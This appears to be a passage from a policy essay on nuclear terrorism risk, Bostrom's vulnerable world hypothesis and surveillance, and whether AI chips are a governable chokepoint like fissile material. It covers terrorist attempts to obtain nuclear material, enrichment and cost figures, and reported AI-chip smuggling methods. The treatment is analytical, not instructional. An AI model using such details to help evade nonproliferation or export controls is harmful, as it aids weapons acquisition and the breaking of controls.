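This multiplication is valid only if the hurdles are independent, meaning that clearing one does not change the chance of clearing the next. They probably aren't, because a group good enough to rob a guarded site without getting caught is probably better than average at smuggling too. Suppose that 99 groups in a hundred have a 50 percent chance at each hurdle and the other has a 90 percent chance. The average chance at each hurdle is still barely more than half. But the exceptional group has about a 12 percent chance of clearing all twenty, so a group picked at random from the hundred has about a 1 in 800 chance. That is more than a thousand times the result of multiplying the average chances together.

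The number of hurdles is also somewhat arbitrary. Mueller could have counted finding a smuggler and trusting him as one hurdle or as two, and with even odds at each, every extra hurdle halves the estimated chance of success. A group that fails at one step may also be able to try again or take a different route.

Mueller can reasonably reply that the exceptional group in the example may not exist, and that nobody has identified one. Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder. For example, recruiting more experts improves a group's chance of solving the technical problems, but it also adds people who might talk. The exact odds are therefore of little use, but the chain shows that a plan with many steps can be unlikely to succeed even when no single step is very hard. Bunn and Wier mostly discuss what happens after a group has the material, so much of Mueller's list concerns hurdles they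 assume the group has already cleared.

### Why a state would keep its bombs

In 2002 and 2003 the American government worried that a hostile state might give terrorists a nuclear bomb to carry out an attack it dared not make itself. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no sensible leader would do this, because the victim would find out where the bomb came from.

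The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of Lieber and Press's article, reports that investigators have traced 73 percent of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the group responsible. The figure is 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Investigators would presumably examine a nuclear attack even more thoroughly. Once they knew the group, they would have little trouble finding the state behind it, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. In 2013, by Lieber and Press's count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Giving terrorists a bomb would therefore be as suicidal for a state as using one itself.

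The list of suspects is longer now. Iran backs Hezbollah and other armed groups, and by June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. In 2017 the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Three suspects are still not many, but one of them might hope that another would get the blame. The argument also depends on leaders fearing retaliation, and those who already expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, have less reason to fear it.

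Even so, deliberate transfer seems the least likely route. Bunn and Wier agree, also because of the risk of retaliation. The threat of retaliation does much less to prevent theft, because a government cannot be deterred from something it doesn't know is happening, although it might guard its material better if it expected to be blamed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives roughly this reply, as its title suggests.

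### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Two groups are known to have made a serious effort to get a nuclear weapon.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a nuclear apocalypse. It had thousands of members in Japan, some of them trained scientists, a large following in Russia, and assets that may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium, but it had no way to enrich the natural uranium it would have found there. The cult also tried to buy a weapon. One of its leaders, Kiyohide Hayakawa, went to Russia many times, and US Senate investigators found that his notes included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. No sale is known to have followed.

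The cult turned to chemical weapons and had more success. Its chemists made the nerve gas sarin, and in March 1995 its members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum had the same money and intentions in both cases, but it could not buy highly enriched uranium the way it could buy the ingredients of sarin, through front companies.

Al-Qaeda's first known attempt to buy uranium was in Sudan in about 1993. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that he had helped arrange the purchase of a cylinder of supposed uranium for $1.5 million. He did not know whether the deal went through or whether the uranium was real. The offer was probably a fraud, which is common in illegal sales because buyers cannot go to the police.

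Al-Qaeda later got better advice. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan, where the scientists ran a charity. According to accounts of their later questioning, bin Laden said that an Uzbek militant group had got him some nuclear material, and the scientists told him that it would not make a bomb. Mahmood had worked on reactors and uranium enrichment, but neither man was a weapons designer. Pakistan detained both that October, and the American invasion soon drove al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan, where it had been able to hold such meetings.

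Bin Laden remained interested. Bunn and Wier report that early in 2003 a Saudi cleric gave him a religious ruling that a nuclear attack on American civilians would be permissible if nothing else would stop American actions against Muslims. But as far as is publicly known, neither group ever had enough material to test whether its people could do anything with it.

### The forecasts and the record

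Warnings of nuclear terrorism are almost as old as the bomb. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, thought it might already be too late to prevent a few homemade bombs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several people gave numerical estimates of the danger.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was "more likely than not" if governments did not change course. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked a group of security experts to estimate the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world in the next ten years, and their average answer was 29.2 percent. The question did not specify who would carry out the attack. A paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024) wrongly describes the figure as the chance of an attack on the United States.

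In 2006 Bunn published a mathematical model of the risk of nuclear terrorism. He multiplied the number of groups that might try by the number of attempts each would make in a year, and by the chances of obtaining the material, producing a working bomb and delivering it. Using figures he considered plausible but offered only as an illustration, he calculated a 29 percent chance of an attack within a decade. That is close to the Lugar average, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rest on judgements from the same small community of experts.

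Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that expert estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two. These figures are not directly comparable, because the low one, from Mueller's hurdles, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while the high one, from Allison, covers a decade. A 50 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year, which still leaves an enormous gap between the estimates.

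No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since these forecasts were made. The table shows how surprising that would be if each forecast was right and the yearly chance stayed the same.

| Forecast | Chance within ten years | Chance per year | Chance of no attack by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | 50% (he said more) | 6.7% | 22% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | 29.2% | 3.4% | 48% |
| Bunn's model, 2006 | 29% | 3.4% | 50% |

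So the record is evidence against Allison's forecast, though not decisive, and it is hardly evidence against Bunn's. If Bunn was right, the chance of twenty years without an attack was about 50 percent. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's estimate and a risk of practically zero were equally likely should now think there is about a one in three chance that Bunn was right. Ruling out a steady risk of 3.4 percent a year by the usual statistical standard of one in twenty would take almost ninety years without an attack.

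Allison returned to his forecast in an article for NDU Press (2018), citing in support the investor Warren Buffett, who would not let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism. Buffett argued that small risks add up. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, one is almost certain within fifty years. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish the yearly chance. At 1 percent a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39 percent.

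Allison's better defence is that his forecast depended on governments carrying on as they were, and they didn't. Downes and Hobbs note that states spent billions of dollars on nuclear security in the six years up to the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016, and reduced their use of highly enriched uranium. The absence of an attack may be a success for people who took Allison seriously, but it is also what we would expect if there was never much danger.

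Mueller suspects the second. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, he recalls that since 1958 experts have predicted a rush of new nuclear states, and that John F. Kennedy thought there might be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1964. Forecasters have tended to overestimate how fast the bomb would spread. But those predictions were about governments, many of which decided against having a bomb, whereas al-Qaeda wanted one.

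Downes and Hobbs would stop estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash because there are plenty of crashes to count, but there have been no nuclear terrorist attacks. The estimates are therefore degrees of belief, and two experts can each be consistent and still differ by a factor of millions. Downes and Hobbs think models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree. Bunn's model and Mueller's hurdles help with that because both treat getting the material and using it as separate steps, and there is more evidence about the first. No group is publicly known to have obtained even a kilogram of bomb material, although at least two had the money and wanted it. This suggests that the chance of getting it has been low, at least while governments kept control of their stocks. It isn't evidence about what a capable group would do with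 enough material, because as far as anyone knows, no such group has had the chance to try.

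## What would follow if anyone could build a bomb

Three writers have imagined a world in which weapons of mass destruction are cheap or easy to make, and all three expected catastrophe. They say less about power, because someone who can destroy a city can't necessarily make anyone obey him.

### Cheap weapons, free knowledge and easy nukes

In a passage from his 1965 book *On Escalation*, which Wellerstein quotes at length, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world and considered what would happen at different prices.

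| Price of the machine (1965 dollars) | What Kahn expected |
|---|---|
| About $10 | Almost inevitable destruction, within minutes or within years |
| Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Much the same |
| Millions to tens of millions | A great improvement, but still very dark prospects |
| Ten to a hundred times more | Better again, by an order of magnitude |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | Probably no machine, since only the largest nations could pay |

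Raising the price from ten dollars to hundreds of thousands hardly helps, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths could still pay. A higher price helps only when most of them can't afford it. But price is an imperfect guide to who can build something. Kemp's $20 million centrifuge plant would have cost a few million in 1965 dollars, which puts it in the third row, and no group is known to have built one.

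In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were "effectively unavailable". He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or tiny robot could also copy itself.

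Joy thought it quite likely that within twenty years engineers would learn to make "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, but they haven't. He also overlooked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice. Wellerstein notes that scientists have built a polio virus from scratch, which took little money but about a decade of experience in virology.

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics were different and Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bombs are expensive for reasons other than the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a kilotonne of explosive would cost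 only about $50,000.

Bostrom's Szilard has no good options. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing but won't say why, they will ignore him, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it shut out would guess the reason, and any one of them could reveal it. It could ban glass, but glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone they catch with the materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb from what is left.

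### The conditions for a vulnerable world

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The danger comes from three conditions that hold today:

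- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

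Whether an easier bomb would end civilization depends on how easy it is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. A bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon would also be enough to end it, because hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city without needing to coordinate.

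### What the number of actors does to the risk

The risk that someone uses a weapon depends heavily on how many people are able to. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any given year and decides independently. The chance that at least one of N people uses it in a year is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

| Actors able to use the weapon | Chance of at least one use in a year | In ten years |
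|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A lifetime would probably pass without an attack if only ten actors could build a bomb, but if ten thousand could, there would be an attack in most years, even though nobody had become more violent.

Assuming that the actors are independent makes the last row look more certain than it is. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that none of them would ever use the weapon, and a one in ten chance that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a year. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and ten actors still give about a 0.1 percent chance of an attack in a year. But ten thousand actors now give only about a 10 percent chance, because there is a nine in ten chance that none of them would ever attack. In the remaining cases there would be about ten attacks a year. A shared cause had the opposite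 effect with Mueller's hurdles, making success more likely.

Actors also respond to one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to make others more likely, because everyone would then have the idea, though it would also make governments more vigilant. The actors are also hard to count, because a state with the bomb may count as more than one. Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, that for part of the Cold War the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

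Making people less violent would help less than one might expect. Halving everyone's chance of using the weapon would lower the 63 percent to 39 percent. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the overall risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether civilization would collapse after one person used the weapon or only after thousands had. Halving the number of willing users lowers that number by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number of users needed to destroy civilization is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, the risk falls by five to ten percentage points.

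### The power to destroy and the power to rule

More attacks would not necessarily give the attackers power. A government rules because most people regularly pay their taxes and follow its laws. Kahn expected some owners of cheap weapons to play "games of power blackmail", but he does not explain in the passage how they would win.

Gallois's small state could deter a strong one because its enemy knew who had the bomb, believed the threat, and could avoid the damage by not invading. Deterrence needs all three conditions. No private group is known to have tried to meet them with a nuclear weapon, but the logic of deterrence suggests where one would have trouble.

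A state can announce its bomb with a test, and everyone knows where its capital is. A group without territory has to hide, though a hidden bomb is more likely to survive an attack. The group could prove that it has bombs by setting one off in a desert. But if bombs are easy to make, anybody can claim to have one, and a government that receives a hundred threats can't tell which are real. Lieber and Press's argument that a state would not dare give terrorists a bomb would also fail, because it depends on a short list of suspects. If thousands of people could have carried out an attack, a state might do it and let one of them take the blame.

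A group with no cities to lose may be quite believable when it threatens to destroy one, but it is harder to believe that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. A government has little reason to give in to a group that might attack anyway, or whose leader can't control its members.

Whether the target of a nuclear threat can comply depends on the demand. France wanted the Soviet Union not to invade, and the Soviet Union could meet that demand. A government could also pay a ransom or release prisoners, and Bostrom notes that hackers have already disabled city services to extort money. But a government could not satisfy someone who wants the whole world to adopt his religion, or who only wants to see what would happen. Two groups might also make opposite demands, and giving in to either would encourage more threats.

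The groups most likely to meet all three conditions already resemble states. A separatist militia that holds territory has a known location, something to lose and a simple demand, which is to be left alone. A cheap bomb might protect it much as Gallois thought French bombs protected France, and that would equalize power downward. A gang in hiding might extort money but could not govern, and a lone nihilist could only destroy. So a cheap bomb would give some groups more power, but in the hands of most individuals it would mainly spread harm. That harm could still weaken governments if people stopped obeying a state that could not protect them, in which case Orwell's two outcomes, barbarism and the end of the centralised police state, could happen together.

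### How the same premise strengthens the state

Governments would probably try to prevent this, and their measures could leave them with more power. Bostrom finds several milder remedies insufficient because secrets get out, controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. The remaining option inside a country is preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

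Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI software. If the software detects suspicious activity, an officer looks at the recording and can send the police. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. A country that refused to join could shelter people preparing attacks, so he adds global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

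Kahn had reached a similar conclusion about the ten-dollar doomsday machine. He could imagine preventing it only if a "disciplined absolutist power elite" monopolised the knowledge, and he doubted that even this would last. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research voluntarily, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that checking whether everyone had done so would reduce privacy and freedom of action. The Soviet Union also secretly kept making biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them, which makes his example less encouraging.

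Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, so the policy would put about 800,000 innocent people in prison. To keep the number that low, the police would need to narrow the search to about one person in ten thousand. If they wrongly picked out 1 percent of the population, they would imprison 80 million innocent people.

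Bostrom also worries that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but replies that the design could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the data, and that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one during a panic. He adds that even if the risk of tyranny rose, it might be worth accepting. He claims only that the possibility of such a weapon counts in favour of surveillance, not that the case for surveillance outweighs the case against it.

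### Hanson's doubts

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson had yet to see any data showing that small groups were doing more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. The lethality of weapons rose dramatically up to the hydrogen bomb, but by Sandberg's measure nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

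This is a good reply to anyone who claimed in 2018 that the world was already becoming more vulnerable, though it can't cover what people have since done with AI. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a dangerous discovery might come suddenly. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from records of bomb damage before 1945. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in it, so the first chemist to light the sand might burn the whole surface. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a long safe record could mislead people.

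Hanson also thinks extreme cases make bad policy, because for every unlikely disaster that calls for more government, someone can imagine another that calls for less. He describes one in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. Someone whose mood changes every month, and who would die in any month it turned suicidal, needs a thousand safe months in a row to live 83 years. A world government would have the same problem over a much longer period, and one suicidal or deluded leadership could destroy everyone. In a divided world, other powers take the place of one that destroys itself. A reader replied that governments have protections against sudden moods, such as elections spread over several years.

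Hanson's argument depends on the damage staying local, because having many countries is insurance only if the others survive when one collapses. If any country could set off Kahn's doomsday machine, having more countries would make global destruction more likely.

### Whether the policing would be worse than the weapon

Bostrom accepts that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. According to a 2005 post on Econlib, a totalitarian state lasts only if its next generation of leaders still believes in it, but to keep up with freer countries it has to expose those future leaders to outside influences that weaken their belief. A world government would have no rival countries and no outside influences. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed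 by such a government would have nowhere else to go.

Others doubt that surveillance would be necessary. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the essayist says that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease. A government that could watch everyone might also use the system to stay in power instead of preventing disasters. A critic answered that if vaccines were enough, the disease would not be the kind of threat Bostrom describes. That is correct, but it makes the need for surveillance partly a matter of definition and leaves open whether any real technology fits his description. Another critic suggested that strict surveillance could be temporary and limited to certain activities. But Bostrom himself quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

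Nielsen dislikes Bostrom's remedy but wants to know whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and preserve people's liberties. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know about people. But these organizations have operated in countries with courts, elections and a free press, which a world government might not have. Nielsen is also uneasy that such technical solutions give more power to the people who build the technology.

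Bostrom suggests narrower measures, mostly controls on equipment. For example, governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to have machines that make DNA, and everyone else would order DNA from them. This would create an artificial chokepoint, and most people would not have to wear a camera. The same approach would not work against easy nukes, because everyone already has glass, metal and batteries.

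## Whether AI chips are a counterpart to fissile material

Several writers think AI already has a chokepoint in the specialised chips that train its models, whereas Bostrom would have to create one for engineered diseases. If these writers are right, the argument's fourth premise is wrong, because it claims that nothing an AI system needs is both indispensable and beyond the reach of small groups and individuals. Chips are most plausible as a barrier to training a new model. Someone who obtains a finished model can skip training, as a thief with highly enriched uranium can skip enrichment.

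### Training as enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison in detail in an appendix. A country mines uranium ore, refines it into a concentrate and enriches the concentrate to a low level or to the high level needed for a bomb. Similarly, a country turns raw materials into chips and uses the chips to train an AI model to some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, outsiders can potentially monitor them, and the product can be useful or dangerous.

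An AI chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles fissile material. Sastry and colleagues point out that the chip does the processing, while data is the material being processed. By the same logic, a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and the finished model is the counterpart of highly enriched uranium. The nuclear record is therefore less encouraging than it first looks, because governments have done much better at guarding bomb material than at controlling centrifuges. A.Q. Khan's network shipped centrifuge parts across several borders for years, but there is no confirmed case of it selling material for a bomb.

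Chips are easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, because very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production. TSMC in turn depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the circuits. According to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips have only one. A chipmaker that ASML refuses has no equivalent supplier, unlike Khan's buyers, who could try another workshop if one refused them.

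AI chip design is less concentrated than it was. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip it develops with Google. These TPUs had the combined computing power of two million H100s. Analysts often use the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, as a unit of computing power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building on this concentration with a policy called compute security. Governments would track every high-end chip, much as they account for fissile material, and stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and small pariah states. The measures include monitoring shipments, counting the chips in data centres, checking that owners really scrap obsolete ones, and adding software that reports each chip's location. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this to be enough,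 so they also want better protection for model weights and safeguards against misuse of the models that companies offer to the public.

### Chips and the six tests

Fissile material passed most of the six tests of a chokepoint, with some doubt about detection. Chips do worse.

Every leading AI model has needed large numbers of chips, so they are indispensable for building such models. But developers can rent chips from data centres instead of owning them. Highly enriched uranium can't be rented for a bomb, because the explosion uses it up. Some specialised models also perform impressively with much less compute than the leading general ones, and Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on large amounts of compute would miss small military systems.

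Advanced chips are probably harder to make than enriched uranium, since several countries enrich uranium on their own but none makes advanced chips entirely by itself. Buying a chip is much easier than making one. An indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip, or the price of a car. The difficulty of making chips therefore limits who can manufacture them, but it is a barrier to buyers only if they need thousands.

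A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more time is lost exchanging data between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for the next few years, but can train on inferior Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to. Lower-grade uranium can't be substituted in this way, because ordinary reactor fuel won't produce a nuclear explosion however much of it someone collects.

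Like fissile material, AI chips can't easily be copied. Stealing a chip leaves its owner with one fewer, and making another takes a factory. But chips don't get used up, so a thief can train one model after another with them, as the owner of a centrifuge can enrich one batch of uranium after another.

Large data centres are easier to find than centrifuge plants. US prosecutors say a group linked to the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and sent them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports officials' complaint that Nvidia should have noticed, because OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space it would have needed. That is about 600 times the power of a centrifuge hall that could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in a year. At the same ratio, though, $25 million worth of servers would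 need only one megawatt, which is much less conspicuous. Chips in transit are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. The group allegedly fooled inspectors by using a hair dryer to peel the stickers off real servers and then putting the stickers on dummies.

Chips differ most clearly from fissile material in how many lawful uses they have. Highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, but the same chip can train a model to read X-rays or to break into computers, and the seller can't tell which from the order. Governments therefore have to judge the customer instead of the product, which takes far more information. When officials complained about OBON, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity and not "a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but most start-ups that buy chips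 are probably legitimate businesses.

### Whether anyone can keep chips from others

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no excludable input, one whose holders can keep others from using it, that is comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

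They accept that chips are the closest candidate but argue that chips fall short for several reasons. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. The dominance of a few companies is temporary, because export controls give other countries a reason to develop their own chips, and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading quickly. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware. The leading models may also stop depending on huge amounts of compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears that adding more compute will stop producing breakthroughs.

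Their conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Controls on centrifuges also had gaps, which Pakistan exploited, but they still slowed some countries down. Sastry and colleagues, who do think chips are excludable, agree that the effect won't last. They suggest that controls may influence when others get a capability rather than whether they do, and that society should use the delay to prepare. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a temporary barrier is worth building institutions around.

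Horowitz and Kahn's examples also mostly concern China, which has more engineers and money than almost any other country, whereas Premise 4 concerns small groups and individuals. China learning to do without ASML would not help an armed group build a chip factory. It would add a second supplier, and the group would benefit only if that supplier were less careful about its customers.

### The work that shrinks

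The largest difference between chips and centrifuges is that the amount of work centrifuges must do is fixed. A kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 193 separative work units (SWU) to produce, as it did in 1945, because the amount is a matter of arithmetic. An inspector who counts a country's centrifuges can therefore calculate how long it needs to make enough material for a bomb, which analysts call the breakout time.

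Someone who counts a country's AI chips can calculate how many operations they perform in a year, but not what a developer could achieve with them. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f every year, a thousandfold fall takes ln(1,000)/ln(f) years. The table gives this time for three assumed values of f.

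| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Suppose that training a model today takes 10,000 chips, which cost $350 million at the price in the indictment. If the number of chips needed fell a thousandfold, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with ten chips, for $350,000. In 1965 dollars, the price would have dropped from about $35 million to about $35,000. On Herman Kahn's scale for his doomsday machine, that takes it from a price he thought would greatly improve the world's chances to one hardly better than ten dollars. Few AI models resemble a doomsday machine, but Kahn's point about how many people could afford one applies to any dangerous capability.

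The rate is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in size, data and purpose, and it depends on which capability they measure. Some of the savings may also work only in very large training runs, and so be little use to a small group, and the past rate may not continue. But the table leaves out improvements in chips. If each dollar also bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the cost of a capability whose compute needs fell threefold a year would drop a thousandfold in 5.1 years instead of 6.3. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a thousandfold drop takes ten years, about half the time Iran needed to get from its first centrifuge blueprints to a working cascade.

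Enrichment became cheaper too, but mainly through a single change, from diffusion to centrifuges, and a bomb's worth of uranium still requires a minimum of about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Nobody has found a comparable minimum for most AI capabilities, though there presumably is one.

Falling costs also benefit the leaders, who keep buying more chips, so not everyone can catch up with them. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sastry and colleagues cite a projection that, if the trends up to 2024 continued, training a leading model would cost 2.2 percent of American output in 2032, about the same share as the Apollo moon programme took in a year. The most capable model at any given time may therefore remain too expensive for small groups, even as each particular capability gets cheaper.

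Which of these matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a disease is just as dangerous if a better model exists elsewhere, but the better model's owners may have had several years to use it to develop vaccines. Sastry and colleagues recommend using a lead in this way because they expect risky capabilities to become possible with "ungovernable" compute, meaning chips too ordinary or too few to be worth controlling.

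### The American rules in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips for Chinese companies in other countries, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in Southeast Asia installed large numbers of American chips, and many of these centres served Chinese customers. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

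A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the seller has to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator won't disclose this, the government presumes the seller knew the limit would be exceeded. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

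Under one part of the rule, shipments to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were added to the list because chips sent there might end up in China, although buyers headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement by filing reports. The rule also exempts computing power that only runs commercial recommender systems (software that chooses which product or video to show next), an exemption that would make no sense for bomb material.

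The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it. At the price in the indictment, they would cost about $27 million, close to Kemp's $20 million for a centrifuge plant.

At sixteen bits, a common length for training, 12 million units is 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that rate, they would need about 386 days to do 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses a systemic risk. If the compute needed then fell threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 43 days two years later. An unchanged limit would therefore allow the training of more capable models every year,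 and Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such limits at least annually.

The same rule removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had already said in 2025 it would not enforce the Biden administration's package of AI rules, which included that control. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tracking chips after sale, but this is still only a proposal in the Senate, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

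The United States also now lets companies sell China some of the chips it once blocked. In January 2026 it began to review applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 is newer than the H100 but has the same rating under the rule. By 11 May the government had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers had requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

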